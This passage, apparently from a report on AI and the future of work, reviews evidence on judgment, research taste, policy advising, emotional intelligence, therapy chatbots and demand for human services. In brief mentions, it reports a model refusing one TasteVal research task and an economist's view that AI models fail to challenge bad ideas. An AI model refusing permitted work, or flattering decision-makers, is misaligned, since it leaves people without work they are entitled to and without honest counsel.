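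In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and wins each one where they send more than the opponent. Every division of troops loses to some other one, so winning depends on guessing what opponents will do. People may therefore keep an advantage for longer where success depends on anticipating other people.

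In CEO-Bench, the effects of a decision can take weeks to appear, but the company has no staff who might resist it. A real chief executive has to persuade employees to cooperate, which takes authority and knowledge of who will object.

### Choosing experiments

The best recent comparison of AI and skilled people on a series of open-ended decisions comes from AI research. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so the test measured only how well a person or a model chose experiments and interpreted the results.

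The score compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, and leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

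The experts did some things better. The strongest first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. But the experts showed no advantage in originality. An AI system sorted the official submissions by novelty and found that neither the models nor the experts had invented a method or component from scratch.

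Choosing experiments resembles running a company in one important way, because someone with a limited budget has to decide what to try next from ambiguous results. The comparison is otherwise weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the experts and models a goal, a quick and reliable score, and the chance to try again if they failed. A company that enters a new country has to decide what it wants there. It may wait years for results while rivals react, and it can't go back and try a different country first.

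When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the score of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the experts always had the rule. Still, the drop fits the idea that AI's lead shrinks when nobody supplies a measure of success.

*TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste, and strategic taste is harder to score. Anthropic tried by collecting experienced safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time. A perfect score would show that a model matches people's taste, but not whether its own taste is better.

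The TasteVal result should carry over best to decisions a company can test cheaply. An online shop can show different prices to two groups of customers and learn within days which price earns more. If AI can build a trial version of a product overnight, companies can also use experiments to settle some questions they now leave to an executive's judgment.

### The president's economists

From 2013 to early 2017, Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people using AI could now do most of what the council did.

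He bases this on two jobs he held there. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of that under the direction of senior economists. The other 5 percent included fetching a new tie for the chair, Joseph Stiglitz, after a spill. As chair, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, work he says AI can't do.

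In his view the difference comes from the tasks, not from talent or seniority. Some of the council's economists with decades of experience mostly wrote analysis, so AI could do much of their work too. He considers junior staff at the National Economic Council safer, because that White House office runs meetings and builds coalitions.

This is one person's estimate, and some former colleagues disagree. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected several replies, including one from Casey Mulligan, an economist who built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that the offices needed more economists afterward, because faster research increased the demand for it. On the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman described giving his AI system one sentence about Britain's minimum wage and getting a 90-page paper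 three hours later. The host asked how anyone will know which studies to believe if every side can produce competent ones overnight.

Furman separates what the council did from the more important question of what it should do in future. Claudia Sahm, who worked there as an economist, thinks its most important job is to stop bad ideas. *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes her argument. In the 1960s, Kenneth Arrow, a future Nobel laureate then on the council's staff, wrote a memo against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal, and he called the memo the most valuable thing he ever did. Sahm says AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, while economists on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve do, partly because they have less to lose by saying no.

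Sahm's point about AI's ability may not hold for long, since users can already instruct a model to look for flaws in a plan. Her point about independence is stronger, because an economist on leave can object, resign and talk to reporters, while the president's aides choose the model and its instructions.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, considers "reading-the-room" the most important skill in the White House and doubts that AI will ever be good at it. Some of that skill is ability, but much of it is knowing things nobody writes down, such as which two advisers argued that morning. AI doesn't know this partly because people don't include it in their meetings. If Furman is right about the numbers, the ten people who remain owe their jobs mainly to access and authority, and less to being better economists.

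### Learning judgment without junior work

Those ten people also had to learn their trade, and economists become more capable by doing junior work such as writing memos. According to Irwin, Sahm pointed out that Furman's former staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found the Yale Budget Lab, among other things.

Employers pay junior staff for routine work, and the training that comes with it is almost free. Suppose a junior analyst costs $90,000 a year, including the time senior colleagues spend teaching, and writes reports worth $90,000. If AI can write the same reports for $5,000, an employer who still hires the analyst is in effect paying $85,000 a year for training. The analyst can then take those skills to a rival, so few firms would pay for that training.

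Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but together they run short of experienced people. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members who each serve for 20 years, so 50 retire every year. If one junior in four reaches senior level, firms need to hire 200 juniors a year to replace them. If they hire only 40, only ten a year will. Once those smaller groups reach senior level, the number of seniors falls by 40 a year, to 600 after ten years and 200 after twenty.

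If AI acquires good judgment before then, the economy won't need the other 800, though the young people who never got a start will still have lost out. If it doesn't, the remaining seniors will be scarce and well paid. They could resemble the prosperous strategists of the abundance scenario, but there would be fewer of them every year.

Junior work may not be the best training, however. Csaszar and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs with more experience carrying out projects were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. In other studies, people predicted better when they considered more factors and updated their beliefs on new information. Pilots already train in simulators, and a business simulator could let a beginner run a company for 500 simulated days in an afternoon. Simulators can teach people to read accounts and respond to competitors, but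 probably not to judge which colleagues to trust.

Someone else could also pay for the training. Medical students borrow to learn their profession, and the US government helps to fund hospital training posts. Furman told Bloomberg that he expects universities such as Harvard to become more vocational, according to ПРАЙМ's *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026). That would move the cost from employers to students and taxpayers, and people who can't afford the extra years of study would find it harder to get in.

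### Who answers for the outcome

Even if people lose their advantage in ability, the law may still keep them in charge. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

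There are good reasons for such rules. The threat of ruin or prison deters people, and nobody can threaten an AI system in the same way. Investors and voters also want someone they can question and remove. Being good at predicting doesn't give anyone the right to choose goals for others. An AI might forecast exactly how a new road would affect a town's traffic and park, but the residents would still have to decide which they care about more.

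But the rules protect a person's position more than their influence. A director can satisfy the law by approving whatever the AI recommends, and may have good reason to approve it. In the Kickstarter experiment, mixing in the best investor's judgment made the forecast worse, and shareholders won't want to pay for worse forecasts. Courts might eventually treat ignoring the AI's advice as negligence.

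People harmed by a decision can be compensated even if no human made it, because companies already pay damages and buy insurance. Lawmakers can also change rules that require a human decision-maker if those rules become expensive, as Utah did when it let an AI system renew prescriptions.

Authority over goals will probably last longest, because it belongs to owners and voters, who have the most to lose by giving it up. But people can keep this authority and still have no job, since voters aren't paid to vote and shareholders earn money from their shares, not from choosing directors.

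Where the law does create a job, the pay depends on what the person has to do. Suppose a director who signs faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of a $2 million penalty, an average cost of $10,000 a year. If any sensible adult could sign, competition would keep the pay close to $10,000 plus a fee for the hours worked. This follows Autor and Thompson's argument that pay falls when machines take over the expert tasks in a job and leave the simple ones.

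If the director has to find the flaws that an AI missed, few people will qualify and the pay could be very high. It could also be high for someone with a reputation that nobody can copy, such as a founder whose bank has trusted her for 20 years. But Ide and Talamàs's model suggests that even these people could earn less as AI gets better at judging other people.

High pay for a few people doesn't support many others. If ten advisers do the work of 35 and total pay stays the same, each of the ten could earn three and a half times as much, but the other 25 would need other work. All 35 would stay employed only if the president wanted three and a half times as much advice.

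## Emotional reasoning and care

If people leave routine work for strategy and care, as the abundance scenario describes, most of them will probably go into care, since a hospital with one chief executive employs hundreds of nurses. They may have an advantage there because they are better at care than machines, or because patients want a person even when a machine does the work just as well.

A nurse visiting a patient before his operation may notice that he is frightened, though he insists he is fine. She may calm him by explaining what the anesthetist will do. She may also feel some of his fear, and he may believe that she does. These are four different things, and testing a machine can establish only some of them.

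| In the nurse's visit | Can tests of a machine's performance settle whether it can do this? |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the fear | Yes. Researchers can compare its answers with what patients were feeling. |
| Responding well | Mostly. Researchers can measure whether patients get calmer and stay calmer. |
| Feeling with the patient | No. A model trained on human writing can produce a sympathetic person's words whether or not it feels anything. |
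| Being believed to feel with him | No. That depends on the patient, who may change his mind when he learns what he is talking to. |

A nurse's behavior doesn't prove that she feels anything either. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, she may show concern she doesn't feel, and the patient may not notice. She earns her living by responding well and being believed.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

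Psychologists test emotional intelligence with questions that have right and wrong answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models got 81 percent right on average, compared with 56 percent for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

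In two of the tests, the test-taker identifies what someone is feeling. For example, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker picks Alfonso's most likely emotion from five options, including relief and regret. In the other three tests, the test-taker chooses what to do or think. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting, and the options range from canceling the meeting to offering him time later in the week.

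The gap of 25 points is large, but the comparison favors the models. Experts or psychological theories determine the right answers, and the models were probably trained on the theories. Several of the question lists are online. The human test-takers were mostly students and paid online volunteers, not nurses or therapists. The questions describe each scene in words, so the test-taker reads that a colleague is "very sad and desperate" instead of having to notice it. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which software recognizes emotions in video and audio about as accurately as people do, but their own tests didn't cover that.

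Memorized answers can't explain everything, though. The psychologists also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions for all five tests, and 467 people then took old and new versions. The new tests were as difficult as the originals, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46).

Developers have since replaced all six models with stronger ones, so 81 percent probably understates what current models would score. More recent experiments use live conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a recent emotional experience in a five-minute text chat with either another participant or an AI model. The model was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, which ran in spring 2026. People who talked to an AI found it much more supportive than they had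 expected, while those who talked to a person got about as much support as they had expected. The human partners were untrained strangers, and people who hope to be paid for emotional support should be held to a higher standard.

Writing one good reply is also easier than running a good therapy session. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports on research at Aarhus University in which chatbots ran full sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment. The chatbots could conduct a basic session but struggled to adapt it to the individual.

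### Chatbots as therapists

Clinical trials test whether people get better, which matters more than whether a reply sounds kind. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau studied Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers had been developing since 2019. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks with daily reminders and could keep using it for another four. The rest went on a waiting list.

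After eight weeks of using Therabot, people with depression had 51 percent milder symptoms on average and people with anxiety 31 percent, while a third group's concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. All three groups improved more than people on a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group treated by therapists, so that comparison relies on other studies with other patients. People on a waiting list also know they are not being treated, which can make any treatment look better.

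Staff supervised Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Users spent about six hours each with the chatbot, or roughly 640 hours in total. If each of the 28 interventions had taken an hour, together they would have taken less than 5 percent of that time. Supervision actually took more time than that, because the team also reviewed conversations and had to be ready to act quickly. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no such system was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. Even so, a clinician who only supervises could look after many more patients than one who treats them herself.

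#### Beating group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, compared a chatbot called Kai with human therapists. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. At the end, anxiety was 2.2 points lower with Kai than with group therapy, on a scale from 0 to 21, and well-being was higher. For depression, Kai was clearly better only than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

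*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, covers 977 students in what appears to be the same trial and gives the average anxiety scores.

| | At the start | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

More than half of Kai's lead over group therapy came from students in group therapy getting worse. Group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so Kai beat a treatment that wasn't working. Large groups may be one reason. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes weekly 90-minute sessions with 20 students and one psychologist, which leaves four and a half minutes per student. The entry also lists a second experiment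 comparing Kai with individual counseling, a much harder test.

Anat Shoshani, the lead researcher, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The registry describes the trial as self-funded. Shoshani doesn't call AI better than therapy, and she suggests that a weekly group may have been too little for some students during a long period of stress in Israel. Students could use Kai at midnight before an exam, when the group wasn't available.

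In the trial, 58 percent of the students who began with clinical anxiety no longer had it after using Kai, compared with 14 percent after group therapy. The cutoff is a score of 10, so a student who went from 10 to 9 counts as recovered. The students also scored their own symptoms and knew which treatment they were getting. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35 percent of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, though Kai's lead persisted among those who remained.

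According to *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026), the trial reported no serious adverse effects. But it excluded students who were suicidal or had severe mental illness, the average student's symptoms were mild, and licensed clinicians reviewed any message the software flagged as a sign of danger. Many people confide in chatbots without any of these protections.

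#### How far the trials reach

Three months is a short time to study conditions that come and go over years. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a review of trials of earlier chatbots, found that they reduced anxiety by 0.29 standard deviations in the short term but by only 0.08 in the long term, and the long-term effect could be due to chance. Today's systems are far better at conversation, but nobody has followed their users long enough to know whether the benefit lasts.

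In a trial by Kuta and colleagues (2026), users of another therapy chatbot did slightly better on depression and anxiety than the comparison group, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. A systematic review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found only ten studies of language models that supported treatment, and five of those used written case descriptions.

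The trials are good evidence that a supervised chatbot helps people with mild or moderate symptoms more than a waiting list does, but poor evidence that it matches one-on-one therapy with a good therapist.

For now, the alternative to a chatbot is often no care. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist with 25 appointments a week who sees each client 12 times can treat about 100 people a year, so a chatbot that treated the other 1,500 would not replace any therapists. It could still take clients from therapists later, because some of the 100 might decide that the chatbot is good enough.

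Lonely people may be among the first to decide that. In the student trial, students who felt very lonely used Kai about twice as much as those who did not. Paid human companions might have expected to find customers in the same group.

### Who people want to hear from

The trials assigned people to a treatment, so they don't show what people would choose. Experiments on empathy do show this, but their results seem to contradict one another.

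In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a person. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, when they thought a human had sent it. Most of the difference came from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and it was smaller for replies that mainly showed understanding.

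Some participants suspected, unprompted, that their human correspondent had used AI, and they felt less supported as a result. So a counselor who lets a chatbot draft her messages saves time but may lose part of what her clients value in her.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that labelling advice as AI-written barely lowered readers' ratings of it. They collected 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a breakup. In the first of two experiments, 641 readers rated some of these on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group that people had written all the advice and another that AI had, regardless of who had written it. They told a third group nothing about who wrote it.

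| | Overall quality, labeled human | Overall quality, labeled AI | Author seems to share the feelings, labeled human | Author seems to share the feelings, labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

Labeling advice as AI-written lowered its ratings slightly, but the drop was not significant by the researchers' standard. GPT-4's better writing raised quality ratings by more than the label lowered them, so readers still rated AI advice they believed came from an AI above human advice they believed came from a human. GPT-4 had no such lead on whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings.

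Differences between the experiments make the two results easier to reconcile. Readers in the breakup experiment judged advice meant for someone else, so they could consider only whether it was good. Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles, so it mattered more to them whether anyone cared. Festor and colleagues also told GPT-4 to sound human and kept only its most human-sounding texts, which may have weakened the effect of the label.

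#### Choosing, and getting something else

In the four studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants preferred to get empathy from a person. But when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better, felt more heard, and thought the replies had taken more effort. They might have liked the AI replies more because they had chosen AI themselves.

Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had wanted an AI and got one rated it clearly above a human partner. The conversations did not cause this difference, because a model that scored the transcripts rated the AI equally empathic toward people who had wanted it and people who had not.

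The results for people who wanted a human but got an AI matter more for jobs. Their preference removed the AI's lead in ratings, but they still rated the conversation about as highly as others rated one with a human stranger, and were slightly more satisfied.

Unlike in the earlier studies, most participants in these experiments (between 63 and 76 percent) chose the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people more afraid of being judged than a single message does. Participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental, and these two expectations best predicted their choice. The human they could choose was also a stranger. In another of their studies, where "human" could mean a friend or a partner, 82 percent were willing to discuss personal issues with a human and 25 percent with an AI.

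Shi and colleagues list the use of strangers as a limitation. It does limit what their study can show about friendship, but it resembles paid care more closely, because a new client and a therapist are also strangers, though the therapist has training.

#### Preferences that move

Preferences also changed with experience. After the five-minute chat, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person.

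In a longer study, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and OpenAI supplied conversation data. The share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25 to 32 percent, while the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 82 to 77 percent. Willingness to confide in a human fell by 10 points among participants asked to talk about personal matters, but hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

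These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom the participants actually called when they were upset. Talking to a person also made people more likely to choose a person. But an AI is available at any hour for almost nothing, so most people will probably get more practice confiding in machines than in counselors.

### The superhuman therapist

Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that the human touch won't protect jobs indefinitely. In it, an AI does everything the best therapists do. It knows the client perfectly, never tires, is always available and can devote all its capacity to the client's anxieties. Such an AI may cost too much to be practical, but Restrepo asks whether the client would still insist on a human, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because the system that made it lacked the human touch.

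Restrepo expects most people to accept a machine that lacks human warmth if enough compute makes it better in other ways, and concludes that "quantity has a quality all its own". His model therefore treats the human touch as an additional computing cost, so replacing a therapist is expensive but always possible.

His argument depends on what clients are paying for. Suppose an AI session brings the same relief as a session with a therapist and costs $20, and better software later cuts the cost to $2. The most a human therapist can charge then depends on the client.

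| The client | AI session costs $20 | AI session costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only relief | $20 | $2 |
| Would accept a machine that did five times as much | $100 | $10 |
| Would pay $50 more for a person | $70 | $52 |
| Won't talk to a machine | No limit from AI | No limit from AI |

Restrepo treats everyone like the clients in the first two rows, who value human warmth as a quality that a machine can match or outweigh. The therapist's fee then falls with the cost of the machine. If clients want a human therapist for its own sake, the $50 remains however good the machine gets, as long as that preference lasts. Competition between therapists could still lower the fee.

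The thought experiment can't show which kind of client is more common. It assumes an AI that equals the best therapists "from a functional point of view", which leaves out whether clients also want their therapist to be human. Some evidence supports the last two rows of the table. Festor and colleagues report that when Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a person, participants were willing to wait much longer for the person. But most of Shi and colleagues' participants preferred a machine to a stranger, so they either belong in the first row or don't fit the table.

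Therapy may also depend on things that a client wouldn't choose. An essay in Time says that AI therapists remove the awkward moments of working with a person, such as when a therapist sets a boundary, and suggests that clients often overlook the value of those moments. Developers could build an AI that sets boundaries, but a client who disliked them could switch to a more agreeable AI within seconds. Leaving a human therapist takes some effort and perhaps an uncomfortable conversation.

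### A diagnosis, a nurse and a friend

Restrepo's argument works best for the sick child. Parents want the right diagnosis, and they will soon see whether the treatment works. Few would accept a worse diagnosis from a kinder doctor, and they don't have to, because a machine can make the diagnosis and a person can explain it. The doctor's advantage in diagnosis comes from skill, so it ends when machines become more accurate. Someone still has to sit with frightened parents, but by Autor and Thompson's reasoning that work will pay less than diagnosis did.

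A nurse's work is harder to divide. Much of her job security today comes from the physical work, which robots still do badly, rather than from emotional skill. A model with a camera might learn to notice a patient's fear. Reassurance depends partly on skill and partly on presence, and patients differ in how much they want it from a person. Since people expect less judgment from an AI, a man who is ashamed of his drinking might tell an AI about it before he tells her.

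As long as hospitals need nurses for physical work, comforting patients costs little extra, because a nurse can talk to a patient while changing a dressing. If robots learn to do that work, hospitals will have to decide whether to pay someone just to comfort patients. Patients' wish for human company might justify a full salary, or only a short visit each day.

A friend's comfort is the clearest exception to Restrepo's argument. A friend who comes over after someone's mother dies may say clumsy things that would lose marks on an emotional intelligence test. That hardly matters, because her advantage comes entirely from who she is. She knew the mother, she gave up her evening, and she will still be around next month. A machine with a thousand times more compute could write a better letter of condolence, but it couldn't have known the mother.

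Nobody pays her to visit the mourner, though, and an offer of money would spoil the visit. Another person couldn't easily take her place either. A hired stranger would bring some human presence but no shared history, and might be no more welcome than a chatbot.

Paid care depends partly on skill, as a diagnosis does, and partly on a relationship, as friendship does. A helpline worker who talks to each caller once has little besides skill to offer, and machines have already caught up with untrained people in short text conversations. A therapist whom a client has trusted for ten years, or a hospice nurse who visits the same house every morning, also offers some of what a friend does. Such relationships take time to build, and each carer can keep up only a few dozen.

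## Demand for work done by people

A therapist or hospice nurse can keep up only a few dozen close relationships, so a country that wanted many such relationships would need many carers. The abundance scenario's fourth premise is that demand for this kind of work is large. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, makes the fullest case for it in *What will be scarce?*

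### From cheap goods to paid company

Imas argues that as AI takes over the production of ordinary goods, they get cheaper, and people become richer because the same pay buys more. Richer people spend a growing share of their money on the relational sector, the goods and services they value partly because a person provides them. Workers then move into that sector, as they once moved from farms to factories and offices. Baumol's cost disease also makes human services more expensive relative to machine-made goods, which Imas welcomes because the higher prices pay the people who provide the services.

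The relational sector covers far more than art and craft. Imas lists nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, personal trainers and hotel staff, and he told Fortune that performers and artists are "red herrings" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*). By his count, these sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure covers whole sectors, so it presumably includes workers customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks.

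Imas argues that in rich countries spending and jobs will shift toward services provided by people, and that this will keep human work a substantial part of the economy. But he thinks labor's share of national income may well shrink, and that land, energy and compute may take a lot of income.

### What richer people buy

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which spending on it rises when people's budgets grow by 1 percent. As people get richer, goods with an elasticity below 1 take a shrinking share of the budget, and goods with an elasticity above 1 take a growing share. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimate it for the average American household at 0.37 for farm products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. If a household spends $30,000 of its $50,000 budget on services and the budget grows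 by 10 percent, its spending on services will grow by 12 percent to $33,600, raising their share of the budget from 60 to about 61 percent.

Automation can move jobs between sectors by changing prices as well as by raising incomes. When tractors made food cheaper, its share of spending would have fallen even if people had felt no richer, but they also became richer. To separate these effects, Comin and colleagues used data on prices, spending and jobs in 39 countries since the Second World War. Income accounted for 98 percent of the shifts between farming and manufacturing that their model predicts. Prices alone accounted for 27 percent of the predicted shifts between manufacturing and services, which leaves at least 73 percent for income. Imas quotes "over 75 percent", the figure in a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues.

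Estimates of how much prices and income matter depend on how economists model demand. Timo Boppart, using American data, found that the two mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between his result and theirs to his assumption that buyers respond less to the price of services as the economy grows, which makes prices look more important.

Even if income is the main cause, the finding doesn't show that people want human company. "Services" includes phone contracts, banking and video streaming, which need few people. The shift toward services also weakens as countries get richer. In the same estimates, the income elasticity of services in 2000 was 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands. If the Dutch spent 70 percent of their money on services and became 10 percent richer, that share would rise to only 70.3 percent. In rich countries, then, the relational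 sector would have to grow mostly by drawing spending away from other services.

Imas also reports that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Those categories are only partly relational, since entertainment includes televisions and people pay for education partly because employers value degrees.

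Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, comes closer to measuring what Imas's argument needs. He linked household spending to the accounts of about 400 American industries and counted the labor used at every stage of production. Throughout the period from 1980 to 2015, richer households spent a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods and services. Other things equal, economic growth should therefore raise the labor share.

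But the US labor share was roughly stable until about 1980 and has fallen since, which Hubmer attributes to cheaper equipment. Its price relative to consumer goods fell about 3 percent a year until the early 1980s and about 6 percent a year afterward. Firms replaced workers with machines, and after 1980 they did so faster than richer households shifted their spending toward labor-intensive goods and services. So the income effect that Imas relies on is real, but technology has outweighed it in the United States for four decades.

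Hubmer's data also can't separate work that buyers want done by people from work that producers need people to do. A hotel guest pays for the work of laundry staff she never meets, and she wouldn't mind if a machine folded the sheets instead.

### Exclusive prints and handwritten cups

Imas uses an idea from the French philosopher René Girard to explain why demand for human work wouldn't run out. Girard held that people want things because other people want them. This kind of desire depends on comparison, so more goods don't satisfy it.

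Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people would pay more for a good as the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. According to Imas, willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that a random group would be excluded. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer the product's quality from a random exclusion.

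That result concerns exclusivity, which a machine's owner can also offer by making only 100 copies of a watch. Imas and Graelin Mandel therefore asked people to bid for art prints, and varied how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human print by 44 percent and that of an AI print by 21 percent. Imas later said in an interview that exclusivity made no difference for the AI prints, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but human work gained more in both accounts.

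The experiment supports Imas's argument more for art than for care. Nurses' visits aren't sold in limited editions, and few patients value a visit more because others can't have one. The experiments that labeled the same kind of message as human or AI are more relevant to care, and their results were mixed.

Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making to protect thin margins, then decided that this had been a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in its cafés. The company is now hiring more baristas per store.

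One company's change of mind is weak evidence. Starbucks changed its seats, cups and staffing together, so nobody can say how much the baristas contributed. Its customers could have made cheaper coffee at home, so they probably care more about service than most people do. Luckin Coffee, a rival, has also grown quickly with the opposite approach. It takes orders through an app and sells mostly from small pick-up shops, and it overtook Starbucks's sales in China in 2023.

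### The Mongolian economist

The strongest objection comes from Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how good the case for human work can look. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods the person has and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points and human services at most 1, so this person cares far more about goods. But the benefit of extra goods shrinks quickly. If everyone has one unit of human services, people spend 12 percent of their money on them when they have two units of goods, 52 percent when they have five and 99 percent when they have ten. Human services end up taking almost all spending because they are the only thing still scarce.

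The formula assumes that machines keep making more of the same goods. In his essay, Trammell asks what an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 would have predicted by the same reasoning. Mongolians bought horses, yogurt and yurts, and listened to singers. The economist might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tells a version of this story in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*.

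Mongolians did get richer, but the share of their spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. Inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Suppose that in the formula, inventors add four more kinds of goods, each as satisfying as the first, and people spread their ten units evenly over all five. The share of spending that goes to human services then drops from 99 percent to about 3 percent.

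Trammell finds the same pattern in individual products. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. The company could restrict supply and people were attached to the brand, but rivals kept inventing other drinks.

He also doubts that the way rich people spend now shows how everyone will spend in the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich seem to have spent more on human performers than the poor since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet they don't spend like medieval lords, because they can buy things that no lord could. What billionaires buy in 2026 may be just as poor a guide to what ordinary people will buy once AI has invented new products.

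Singers suit Trammell's argument because one recording can serve millions of listeners. Nursing and teaching have no equivalent of a recording, and both have grown into large employers. Trammell attributes this growth to the lack of machines that could do the work. Imas would add that patients and pupils want a person to do it. The growth fits either explanation, because until recently a patient who wanted good nursing had to get it from a nurse.

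Other purchases could also compete with human services for people's money. Beachfront land stays scarce however many robots there are. In lawsuits, advertising and war, each side has reason to spend more when its rivals do, so people might never have enough machine-made legal briefs or weapons. Trammell expects some of the rich to seek status by competing over who owns the most, which doesn't require hiring anyone.

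Trammell concedes that people may always prefer to watch human footballers, and says the outcome could go either way. Imas replies that he is asking only where spending and jobs go in rich countries as ordinary goods get cheap. Trammell answers that AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, so a forecast that leaves them out can't show what will happen to labor's share of income.

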